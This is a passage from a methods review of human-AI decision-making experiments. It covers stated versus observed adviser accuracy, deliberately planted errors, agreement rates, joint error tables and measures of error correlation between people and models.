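Participants saw the machines either on a small map or as an "X-ray" view through the walls. Without AI, the median score was 0.88 with the map and 0.66 with the X-ray view. The adviser, at 0.75, was therefore worse than a typical participant using the map but better than one using the X-ray view. With AI, the median stayed at 0.88 for the map and rose to 0.70 for the X-ray view. It would be reasonable to rely on the adviser more with the X-ray view, regardless of how the view itself affects people's judgement.

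A methods section should therefore give the number of errors of each size and the score that guessing would earn, along with the percentage.

### Stated, shown and true accuracy

An adviser's stated accuracy is the figure researchers may give participants, and its shown accuracy is the share of its answers that are right during the session. A real model also has a true accuracy, which is its score across all the cases it might be used on. A purely scripted adviser has no true accuracy because it only has answers for the cases in the study.

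Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effects of stated and shown accuracy. Their 1,994 participants read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each one would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. After the first 20, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

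Before that screen, people followed a model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or not given. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they had first disagreed with it, compared with 1.4% after the screen.

A second experiment, with 757 people, varied how often the model was right on the first 20 cases. When it was right on all of them, people still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. When it was right on only 55%, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect.

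In a third experiment, 1,042 people saw a model that got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, and then all saw identical predictions for the other 20. The better the model's early record, the more often people followed it later, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also affected how often people followed the model, even among those who had seen it get only 55% of cases right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% in the second experiment was too small to detect an effect.

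They also did this without lying. They built four real models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 test cases, and used 40 speed-dating events on which all four made the same predictions. But the stated accuracies were true only of the 500 cases. On 40 randomly chosen cases, a model with 95% accuracy would make eight or more errors less than once in a thousand tries, so participants who read "95%" had good reason to expect better advice than they got.

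Kokje and colleagues made up the accuracy figures they gave participants in their first face-matching experiment. Participants believed they were working with three algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All the predictions came from Facenet, whose accuracy stayed near 93%, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them the figures were false.

Of the three algorithms, participants did best with the "unknown" one and worst with the "70%" one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants may have followed the "70%" algorithm less than the "95%" one. Their odds of a correct answer with it were about 17% lower when the AI was right and about 44% higher when it was wrong, though neither difference was significant. With 94 people and 14 wrong predictions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the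 one Yin and colleagues found.

If people do follow an adviser less when they believe it is less accurate, understating a good adviser's accuracy will lower their scores, because most of the advice they reject will be right. In a study of an interface, it's usually safest to give no figure, as Liu and colleagues did, or to state the actual accuracy of the advice participants will see.

### Told 85%, shown 58%

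The three accuracies were much further apart in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). In it, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues studied anchoring bias, here the tendency to stay too close to an AI's answer after seeing it. In their first experiment, 47 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model.

The researchers told participants at the start that the model was 85% accurate. Participants then completed 15 training trials. In each, they made their own prediction before seeing the model's prediction and the right answer. The researchers chose these trials so that the model's record would match the claimed accuracy. The closest possible match in 15 trials is 13 correct, or 87%. The model's true accuracy was 70.8% on the data used to build it and 66.5% on the data held back for testing.

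In the 36 test trials, participants saw the AI's prediction before they answered. The researchers picked eight trials on which the model was right and reversed its prediction, which left the advice right on 21 trials, or 58.3%. Without the reversals it would have been right on 29, or 81%, so the reversals account for nearly all of the gap between the accuracy participants were told and the accuracy they saw.

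Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI and varied how long each trial lasted. On the reversed trials, people disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

However, it's hard to call it a bias to follow this AI. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time alone, and that the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance that it is the AI is

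0.85 × 0.30 / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.71.

Participants who believed what the researchers told them should therefore have switched to the AI's answer unless they felt unusually sure of their own. With an accuracy of 58.3%, the same formula gives 0.37, so they should have kept their own answer. The researchers had told participants the higher accuracy, and the training trials had confirmed it.

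The paper's model shows how large the distortion can be. In it, a person combines the odds suggested by the student's data with the odds suggested by the AI's prediction, after raising the latter to a power β. A β of 1 means the person gives the AI its proper weight, and a β above 1 means anchoring. The AI's prediction contributes odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7, if the AI is right 85% of the time, but only 1.4 if it is right 58.3% of the time. Someone who believed the 85% figure and reasoned perfectly would use 5.7. An observer who took 58.3% as the correct figure would calculate a β of about 5 for this person, because 1.4 to the power of 5.2 is 5.7, and would wrongly conclude that the person was severely anchored.

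Collins makes the same objection, arguing that researchers can't study anchoring after deliberately giving people good reason to trust the AI. Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between 85% and 70.8% as realistic, because a model in use may face cases that differ from those in its tests. That does happen, but people who trust such a model are misinformed rather than biased. The defence also doesn't apply to the further fall to 58.3%, which the researchers caused by reversing predictions.

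This criticism doesn't undermine the effect of time, because everyone had heard the same false figure and each person worked under all four time limits. The finding is modest, though, with 47 participants and a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. It also applies mainly to the planted errors. On the other 28 trials, where the model made seven mistakes of its own, people disagreed with it only about 10% of the time, regardless of the time limit.

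### When a person makes the errors live

In a strict Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator may have to choose the errors during the session. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, tested how well people do this. Their web interface lets an operator pick either the correct label for an object or one of four kinds of wrong answer, and displays the accuracy so far. Ten design students used it to simulate a smart kitchen counter that recognises ingredients. They watched a video of 12 ingredients twice, aiming for 50% accuracy the first time and 70% the second.

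At the 50% target, the students averaged 59.1% accuracy, roughly one error too few in 12 ingredients. They hesitated to make mistakes at first. At the 70% target, they averaged 68.7%, which is about as close as 12 trials allow. But this second round was easier because it needed fewer errors and the students had already practised.

The students had more trouble making machine-like errors. They mostly chose mistakes that would make sense to a person, such as mistaking sugar for salt, and hardly ever unrelated ones, such as mistaking a carrot for sugar. One student thought it would be "weird" to fail to recognise an ingredient they could see clearly.

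The students also assumed that the machine would have trouble with the same ingredients they did. They gave a wrong answer for coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with an average of 31.8% for the other ingredients. One student explained that they had never used coconut oil and weren't sure what it looked like. An image classifier trained on thousands of photos of coconut oil would not have that problem, but it might well misidentify a sliced carrot, which the students considered easy.

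This result is a good reason to take the choice of errors away from the operator, although ten students from one faculty are a small sample and professional operators with more training might do better. Jansen and Colombo suggest that researchers fix the number of each kind of error beforehand and let the software assign them at random, so that the operator only has to identify the object. Many studies have avoided the problem by having no errors. Jansen and Colombo cite a 2012 review by Laurel Riek, who found deliberate errors in only 3.7% of Wizard-of-Oz studies of human-robot interaction.

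### Adding confidence and explanations

The students also had to give each answer a confidence score, and they gave higher scores to correct answers. Someone who knows the right answers would naturally do this, but a real model can give wrong answers scores that are just as high. If a script gives every error a low score, participants can catch the errors without thinking about the cases.

A better approach is to make the confidence scores match how often the adviser is right. In the study with 20 cases, the adviser could show 90% confidence on ten cases and be right on nine, and show 60% on the other ten and be right on six, for the planned total of 15 right answers. One of the five errors then comes with high confidence, so participants can use the score but can't rely on it entirely. The researchers would need to rotate which case gets the confident error, because otherwise the way people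 seem to respond to it could be due to one unusual case.

The effect of displayed confidence depends on what other information participants have. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied a model's displayed confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially after they had seen how it performed.

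Explanations are harder to script than scores. An explanation for a wrong answer has to be about as long, fluent and specific as one for a right answer, or participants will learn to recognise errors by the style of the explanation. Writing these explanations by hand used to take considerable effort, but language models can now produce them in seconds.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

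A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi did this with medical advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included practice in critically evaluating AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources.

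Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, so the preset accuracy was 50%. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the language model also generated the flawed information, and the cases came in random order. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, their final choice and sensible next steps. The three physicians who marked the answers did not know which group each answer came from.

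The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the adjusted loss on a flawed case was about 28 points, twice the reported figure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, so the loss was probably even larger for physicians who did.

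The trial gives strong evidence that the planted errors caused the drop, because physicians were randomly assigned to receive them. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison is between advice with planted errors and advice with no mistakes. Physicians without AI might have scored above or below 73.3%, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

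The size of the drop also depends on the script. If each error lowers performance on its own case by 28 points and doesn't affect other cases, one error in six would lower the average by about 5 points instead of 14. Physicians might also respond differently to a rare error, perhaps checking less carefully because the adviser had been right so often.

In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the group let 72 physicians consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. The researchers tested whether a two-part nudge would make physicians less likely to accept the errors. Both arms had the same errors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the nudge. The nudge's benefit in practice would still depend on the error rate, as would the benefit of cognitive forcing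 in the meal-planner study.

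## Setting how often the adviser agrees with the participant

Two advisers can be equally accurate and still agree with the same participant at very different rates. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of cases and the adviser is right on 80%. If the adviser makes the same mistakes as the participant, the participant sees agreement and has little reason to think again. If the adviser errs on cases that the participant gets right, the participant sees disagreement and has a chance to reject the bad advice. Readers can't work out from the adviser's accuracy alone which situation participants mostly faced.

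### The joint error table

The joint error table gives the shares of cases in which both the participant and the adviser are right, only the participant is right, only the adviser is right, and both are wrong. For a task with two options, researchers can calculate the whole table from the participant's accuracy before advice (h), the adviser's accuracy (m) and the agreement rate (g).

Let a be the share of cases on which both are right. The participant alone is then right on h − a, and the adviser alone on m − a. That leaves 1 − h − m + a for the cases on which both are wrong. When there are only two options, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the adviser agrees with the participant whenever both are right or both are wrong:

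g = a + (1 − h − m + a)

Solving for a gives

a = (h + m + g − 1) / 2

In the ten-case example used earlier to explain the usual measures, h was 0.6, m was 0.7 and g was 0.5. The formula gives 0.4, which matches the four of the ten cases that the participant and the adviser both got right.

The next table applies the formula to a participant who is right 70% of the time and an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The bottom row gives the phi coefficient, a measure of error correlation explained below.

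| | Lowest possible agreement | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 50% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
| Both right | 50% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Only the participant right | 20% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Only the adviser right | 30% | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| Phi | −0.33 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

If the participant is right on 70% of cases, the adviser is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, both are right on 56% of cases (0.70 × 0.80) and both are wrong on 6% (0.30 × 0.20), so they agree on 62%. Raising agreement to 86% without changing either's accuracy increases the cases on which both are wrong from 6% to 18%, and cuts the cases on which only the participant is right from 14% to 2%.

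That leaves very little for a study to measure. In 40 trials with independent errors, a participant would be right and then receive wrong advice five or six times. At 86% agreement, this would happen less than once on average, and about 45% of participants would never face it. Researchers couldn't calculate relative self-reliance for those participants, meaning how often they keep a right answer after wrong advice. Complementarity would also be nearly impossible. A participant who always knew whom to believe would score 94% with independent errors but only 82% at 86% agreement, two points more than the adviser alone.

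The two accuracies limit how often the adviser and participant can agree. The adviser is right on 80% of cases and the participant on 70%, so they must disagree on at least 10%, and agreement can't exceed 90%. Because the accuracies add up to 150%, both must be right on at least 50% of cases, so agreement can't fall below 50%. In general, the agreement rate g lies between |h + m − 1| and 1 − |h − m|, where h and m are the two accuracies.

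### Measuring the overlap in errors

An accurate adviser will often agree with an accurate person because both are usually right, so a high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that they share errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares people with vision models, notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of cases if their errors are unrelated.

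The phi coefficient corrects for this. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, one recording whether the participant was right on each case and the other recording whether the adviser was:

phi = (a − hm) / √(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

The numerator of phi is the share of cases in which the participant and the adviser are both right, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. At 86% agreement, the numerator is 0.68 − 0.56 = 0.12. The denominator is 0.183, so phi is 0.65.

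Studies comparing AI models with people often use error consistency instead. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Error consistency is the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce, divided by the excess that perfect agreement would give. In the same example it is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.63. Phi and error consistency are equal when the two accuracies are equal, and both are zero when the errors are independent.

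Neither measure can reach 1 when the accuracies differ. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that a model may therefore look unlike people just because it is more accurate than they are. They also found that estimates of error consistency are very noisy. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. A session of 40 trials therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of how far one participant's errors overlap with the adviser's, so researchers have to pool many participants to check whether they achieved the overlap they intended.

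### What accuracy and agreement leave open

A study can fix both the accuracy and the agreement rate, and so the whole joint error table, without fixing which cases the adviser gets wrong. For example, if 70% of people get each of 20 cases right and the adviser errs on any four, the average agreement rate is 62%. Suppose instead that 90% of people get each of ten easy cases right, 50% get each of ten hard cases right, and the adviser errs on two of each. The average agreement rate is still 62%, and the accuracies are still 70% for people and 80% for the adviser. But the adviser now makes two mistakes that nine in ten people would notice, which could do much more damage to its reputation.

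The table also omits confidence. The four shares could be the same whether an adviser disagrees with people mainly when they are guessing or mainly when they feel certain. The confidence it displays can also vary, so the adviser might sound hesitant or completely sure when it makes the same error as a participant.

When a task has more than two options, the participant and adviser can both be wrong but give different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and they propose a measure that doesn't. Suppose a task has four options, and the participant and adviser are both right on 68% of cases and both wrong on 18%. If their wrong answers always match, they agree on 86% of cases. If their wrong answers never match, they agree on 68%, and if each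 picks a wrong option at random, they agree on 74%.

The formula for a needs a correction in such tasks. If s is the share of joint errors on which the wrong answers match, then

a = (g + s(h + m − 1)) / (1 + s)

which reduces to the earlier formula when s is 1. The value of s also affects what participants experience. A matching wrong answer seems to confirm their mistake, while a different one may at least prompt them to look at the case again, even though the advice won't correct them.

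### Scripting a given agreement rate

Researchers can use a pilot study to predict how often scripted advice will agree with participants. For each case, the expected agreement rate is the share of pilot participants who chose the option that the adviser will recommend. The average of these shares is the expected rate for the whole script.

The choice of cases limits the agreement rates a script can produce. With the ten easy and ten hard cases above, agreement rises to only 70% if all four errors fall on hard cases, and drops to 54% if they all fall on easy ones. To reach 86%, researchers would need to include some cases that most people get wrong and have the adviser make the most common mistake on them. Even then, 86% would be only an average, because participants make different mistakes.

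### Contingent advice and its side effect

Contingent advice can aim at a rate for each participant, because the software chooses the advice after seeing their answer. On a two-option task it needs two settings: the chance of agreeing when the participant is right (r) and the chance of agreeing when the participant is wrong (w). The adviser is right when it agrees with a right answer or contradicts a wrong one, so

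adviser's accuracy = hr + (1 − h)(1 − w)

agreement rate = hr + (1 − h)w

If a participant is right 70% of the time, and researchers want an adviser with 80% accuracy and 86% agreement, the joint error table has both right on 68% of trials and both wrong on 18%. The researchers divide the first share by the participant's share of right answers to get r, which is 0.68 / 0.70, or about 0.97. They divide the second by the participant's share of wrong answers to get w, which is 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.60. The adviser therefore agrees with about 97% of the participant's right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

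These settings have an awkward side effect when participants differ in skill.

| Participant's accuracy | Adviser's accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| 70% | 79.9% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 93.3% |

The researchers may report that the adviser is 80% accurate, even though its advice is much less accurate for the weakest participants and much more accurate for the strongest. If skilled participants then follow the advice more readily because it is better, the researchers might wrongly conclude that expertise makes people trust AI more.

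Klein and colleagues simulate overlapping errors with a model in which one party copies the other's response on some cases and responds independently on the rest. In this model, the settings of 0.97 and 0.60 are equivalent to an adviser that copies the participant's answer on 57% of cases and is right on 93% of the others. Because the adviser copies some of its answers, it is less accurate when paired with a weak participant.

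Rearranging the formula for the adviser's accuracy gives (1 − w) + h(r + w − 1). The participant's accuracy, h, drops out only if r + w = 1, which means that the adviser is as likely to be right when the participant is wrong as when the participant is right, so their errors are independent. If r and w are fixed at values that make the errors correlated, the adviser's accuracy depends on the participant's.

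Researchers could instead estimate each person's accuracy in practice trials and choose settings to match. For someone who is right 90% of the time, settings of 0.87 and 0.80 would restore the adviser's 80% accuracy and 86% agreement. But an accuracy estimate from 20 practice trials has a standard error of about ten percentage points. For someone who is right half the time, no settings will achieve both, because an adviser with 80% accuracy can agree with that person on at most 70% of cases.

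Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of the task so that all participants are equally accurate. This works well for judgements about dots on a screen but less well for medical diagnoses. Where researchers can't do this, they should at least report the accuracy and agreement that participants actually experienced, broken down by participants' skill.

A real model normally gives everyone the same prediction for the same case. Whatever its settings, a contingent adviser may tell one participant "left" and the next "right" about identical pictures, and it may repeat an error that a participant made by clicking the wrong button. Researchers can give it a realistic rate of shared errors, but those errors won't come from anything that makes the case difficult for a machine.

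### When agreement stands in for accuracy

People who don't learn the right answers have to judge an adviser by other signs, such as how often it agrees with them. Agreement is useful when errors are independent, because a more accurate adviser then agrees more often with anyone who does better than chance. But it can be badly misleading when errors overlap. If a participant is right 70% of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with them on 70% of cases. An adviser that is 80% accurate but shares many of the participant's errors could agree on 86%, and would seem better.

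Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how people handle this in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of about 200 dots each for 160 milliseconds and judged which had more. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard an adviser's opinion, and could then revise both. The advisers were represented by photographs of women and recorded human voices, so the results may not fully apply to advice that people believe comes from an AI.

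The software made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each mistake. This procedure settles at the difficulty where a person has an even chance of getting two in a row right, or an accuracy of about 70.7% (the square root of one half). Because participants had similar accuracy, the same contingent settings gave them all nearly the same adviser. About half the participants in each experiment heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual trials.

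In the first experiment, 46 people met four advisers whose errors were independent of theirs. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, only one adviser expressed confidence that tracked her accuracy. Participants gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence tracked their accuracy. These advisers also had more influence, measured by how far participants shifted their own confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, though the differences in trust were weaker without feedback.

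For participants who got no feedback, agreement was one clue to an adviser's accuracy. An adviser with 80% accuracy would agree with them on 62% of trials, and one with 60% accuracy would agree on 54%. The difference is small, but each participant heard each adviser about 100 times and so had many chances to notice it.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, used contingent advice to separate agreement from accuracy. The table shows the settings and the resulting share of trials on which both the participant and the adviser would be wrong.

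| Accuracy | Agreement rate | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% | 5% |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 15% |

The accurate adviser agreed with participants on 60% of trials, close to the 62% that independent errors would have produced. The inaccurate adviser, who agreed on 80%, was more unusual because she agreed slightly more often when participants were wrong than when they were right. Her agreement should therefore have made participants a little less confident in their answers.

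Without feedback, the agreement rate explained about 18% of the variation in trust ratings, and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy explained about 20% and agreement about 6%, so people gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them even when they could learn who was right.

Participants' behaviour reflected the accuracy of advice a little better than their ratings did. Even without feedback, accurate advice had somewhat more influence, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people used their own confidence to judge the advice. People are more likely to be right when they feel sure, so an adviser who disagrees with them is probably wrong when they are confident but may well be right when they are guessing.

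### The same joint error table, different trust

In their third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung recruited 50 people and analysed data from 48. Participants met three advisers, who each agreed with 30% of their wrong answers. When a participant was right, the chance that an adviser agreed depended on how confident the participant was compared with their usual level.

| Adviser | Agreement at low confidence | At middling confidence | At high confidence |
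|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-sharing | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Unbiased | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Anti-bias | 80% | 70% | 60% |

All three advisers had a planned accuracy of 70% and a planned agreement rate of 58%, the rate that independent errors would produce. Their planned joint error tables were therefore identical, with a phi of zero. In practice the advisers differed slightly, because people are right more often when they are confident. If participants were right on 55%, 70% and 85% of trials at the three confidence levels, the bias-sharing adviser would both agree more often and be more accurate than the anti-bias adviser, by about two percentage points in each case.

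With feedback, people trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing adviser least. The small imbalance can't explain this preference, since it favoured the bias-sharing adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people preferred the anti-bias adviser because she gave them more useful information, by supporting correct answers that they were unsure of.

Without feedback, people trusted the bias-sharing adviser most. The difference in trust was statistically significant between her and the unbiased adviser, but not between her and the anti-bias adviser. People also trusted the anti-bias adviser slightly more than the unbiased one, which Pescetelli and Yeung had not predicted, although this difference could be noise. Because the group had only 23 people, the experiment gives better evidence that feedback changes people's preferences than it does for the exact ranking of the three advisers.

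Trust is affected by how often the adviser agrees with participants' confident and unconfident answers, but a study can report accuracy, agreement and even the full joint error table without showing this. Researchers who collect confidence ratings before the advice can report the agreement rate separately for the two kinds of answer, without asking participants to do anything more.

### Agreement with a machine-learning model

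Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked similar questions about advice that participants believed came from a machine-learning model. They scripted the advice and used the speed-dating task from Yin and colleagues' work on stated accuracy. To control how often the advice agreed with participants, they first asked 315 people to answer samples from a pool of 214 cases and rate their confidence.

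Lu and Yin chose 20 cases on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these and wrong on six, so a model that always sided with the majority was 70% accurate. To lower agreement without changing accuracy, they reversed the model's predictions in pairs, one on a case that the majority got right and one on a case that it got wrong. The three resulting models agreed with the majority on 100%, 70% and 40% of cases. If the model and the majority are each right on 70% of cases, they must agree on at least 40%, so the three models spanned the entire possible range.

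Participants' own answers agreed with the three models on 90.2%, 67.3% and 44.6% of the cases. The range was narrower than planned because individuals sometimes departed from the majority, which lowered their agreement with the highest-agreement model and raised it with the lowest-agreement one.

In the first experiment, 301 people worked through these 20 cases and then ten more that pilot participants had felt unsure about. They never learned how accurate the model was. Everyone received the same advice on the last ten cases, but people who had used the model that agreed most often followed it more than those who had used the one that agreed least often. Their final answers matched the advice more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they switched more often after disagreeing, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate and more competent,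 although all three models were equally accurate. They relied on the advice more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 people models that agreed with them 50% or 80% of the time and were 50% or 80% accurate. After the first 20 cases, participants saw the model's accuracy on those cases. From then on, accuracy affected how much they relied on the model, while the earlier agreement had no significant overall effect.

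People relied slightly less on the 80% accurate model when it had agreed with them more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. They had reason to, because someone who agreed with an 80% accurate model on only half the cases was right on at most 70% of them, while someone who agreed on 80% could have been right on all of them.

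Participants therefore seem to use agreement mainly as a substitute for missing information about the adviser's accuracy. A study that tells participants how accurate the adviser is may find that agreement has little effect, but that result wouldn't show that agreement is unimportant in workplaces where nobody knows the system's accuracy.

Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When people were confident on the cases where they agreed, disagreeing on cases they were confident about reduced their reliance more than disagreeing on cases they were unsure about. When they were unsure on the cases where they agreed, their confidence on the cases where they disagreed made no significant difference to reliance.

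This result is less secure because the script did not keep agreement equal. Average agreement with the model ranged from 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 cases across the four groups. Lu and Yin responded by excluding everyone who had agreed on more than eight cases, which left 308 of 402 participants. But agreement depended partly on which version of the task people received, so the exclusions removed different sorts of people from different groups and made the groups less comparable than random assignment had made them. Contingent advice could have equalised agreement without excluding anyone.

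### A study that found little effect

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people rely more on an algorithm that resembles them. Homophily is the tendency to favour people similar to oneself, and here similarity meant making the same predictions. Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants in Pennsylvania and predicted whether police would rearrest each one within three years.

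Fogliato and colleagues controlled agreement by switching between two real models. Each was right on about 66% of test cases, but they sometimes made opposite predictions. The first phase had 15 cases, including ten hard ones on which the models disagreed. After a participant answered a hard case, the software showed the prediction of whichever model produced the required agreement or disagreement. Participants agreed with the advice on nine, five or one of the ten hard cases. This is a clever mix of contingent and replayed advice, because every prediction came from a real model and the researchers could truthfully describe the models as well calibrated (their stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs).

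It also largely avoided the side effect of contingent advice. Participants got about 45% of the hard cases right. If the software agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, its advice on those cases would have been about 46% accurate in the high-agreement condition and 54% accurate in the low-agreement condition. The gap is small because participants' accuracy was close to 50%. If participants had been right 70% of the time, the advice would have been 66% accurate in the high-agreement condition and 34% accurate in the low-agreement condition.

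In the second phase, everyone received advice from one of the models on 15 more cases. The earlier agreement had little effect on how much people relied on this advice. Without feedback, people who had agreed with the model on five hard cases switched to its answer about nine percentage points more often than those who had agreed on one, but agreeing on nine cases did not increase switching further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have found a model redundant when it nearly always agreed with them.

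Agreeing with the adviser made people more confident in their own predictions when they received no feedback. On a five-point scale, those who had agreed on five hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher than those who had agreed on one. Agreeing on nine rather than five added another 0.17 points, but this increase was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Among people who learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

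Feedback also made people rely less on the model. In the low-agreement condition, their final predictions matched its advice on 66% of cases with feedback and 76% without it. Relying less was sensible, because the advice had been wrong on about half the hard cases.

This result may differ from that of Lu and Yin's first experiment because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were likely to be guessing. If Pescetelli and Yeung are right about confidence, people should learn little about the adviser from a disagreement over a guess. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the model was well calibrated and showed them its probabilities, so people had less need to judge it by agreement.

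The study may also have missed a modest effect. It had 493 participants after 369 others failed the attention checks, and it divided them among 18 conditions because it also varied payment and feedback. Each combination of agreement and feedback had about 82 people, compared with about 100 in each group of Lu and Yin's first experiment. The result is stronger evidence for a small effect of agreement on uncertain cases than for no effect of agreement in general.

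### Agreement without a right answer

Moral and personal questions may have no right answer, so researchers can vary agreement without worrying about accuracy, but they still have to decide what the adviser should agree with. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the adviser's decision from its reasons. Their 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, such as how much they cared about achievement or the people close to them. They then read eight everyday dilemmas and saw replies from three AI advisers.

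For each dilemma, the researchers had used a language model to write four replies, one for each combination of two decisions and two values. One adviser recommended the decision the participant's values favoured and appealed to those values. A second recommended the same decision for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. For someone who puts family first, it might recommend taking a promotion because the extra money would help the children.

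Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but not their decision. It received 40% of the choices, about eight percentage points more than the adviser that matched on both and ten more than the one that matched only on the decision. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf, their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched on both.

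However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than from participants' answers to the dilemmas. Someone who values family most might still want the promotion, in which case the adviser meant to disagree would have agreed with them. Asking participants for a first answer to each dilemma would have shown how often this happened, but it might also have changed which adviser they wanted to hear from.

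## How far real models err where people err

To simulate an adviser that shares a realistic number of errors with participants, researchers need to know how many errors real models share with people. In the main measurements below, people were right on about 30% to 40% of the cases that a model got wrong, compared with 50% to 63% of all cases. Models therefore tend to err where people err, but people still have many chances to correct them. Two models' errors usually overlap more with each other than with people's errors.

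### Why errors coincide

The best-known test of whether separate problem-solvers fail independently comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. This works well only if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The researchers told them not to discuss their work, then ran every program on a million random test cases.

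Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on some tests. In a questionnaire, the students had also named mostly the same parts of the problem as difficult.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 agent-written programs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped even between programs written by different agents in different programming languages. Many of the faults came from a few weak points in the specification that all the agents had used.

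Some cases are hard for anyone, and this alone makes a person's and a model's errors coincide more often than chance. Suppose half the cases are easy, and the person and the model are each right on 95% of them. The other half are hard, and each is right on 55%. Within each half, their errors are independent. Both are right on 75% of cases overall, so if their errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong on 6.25% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 10.25%, nearly all of them hard cases, and phi (the measure of error correlation from the previous section) is 0.21.

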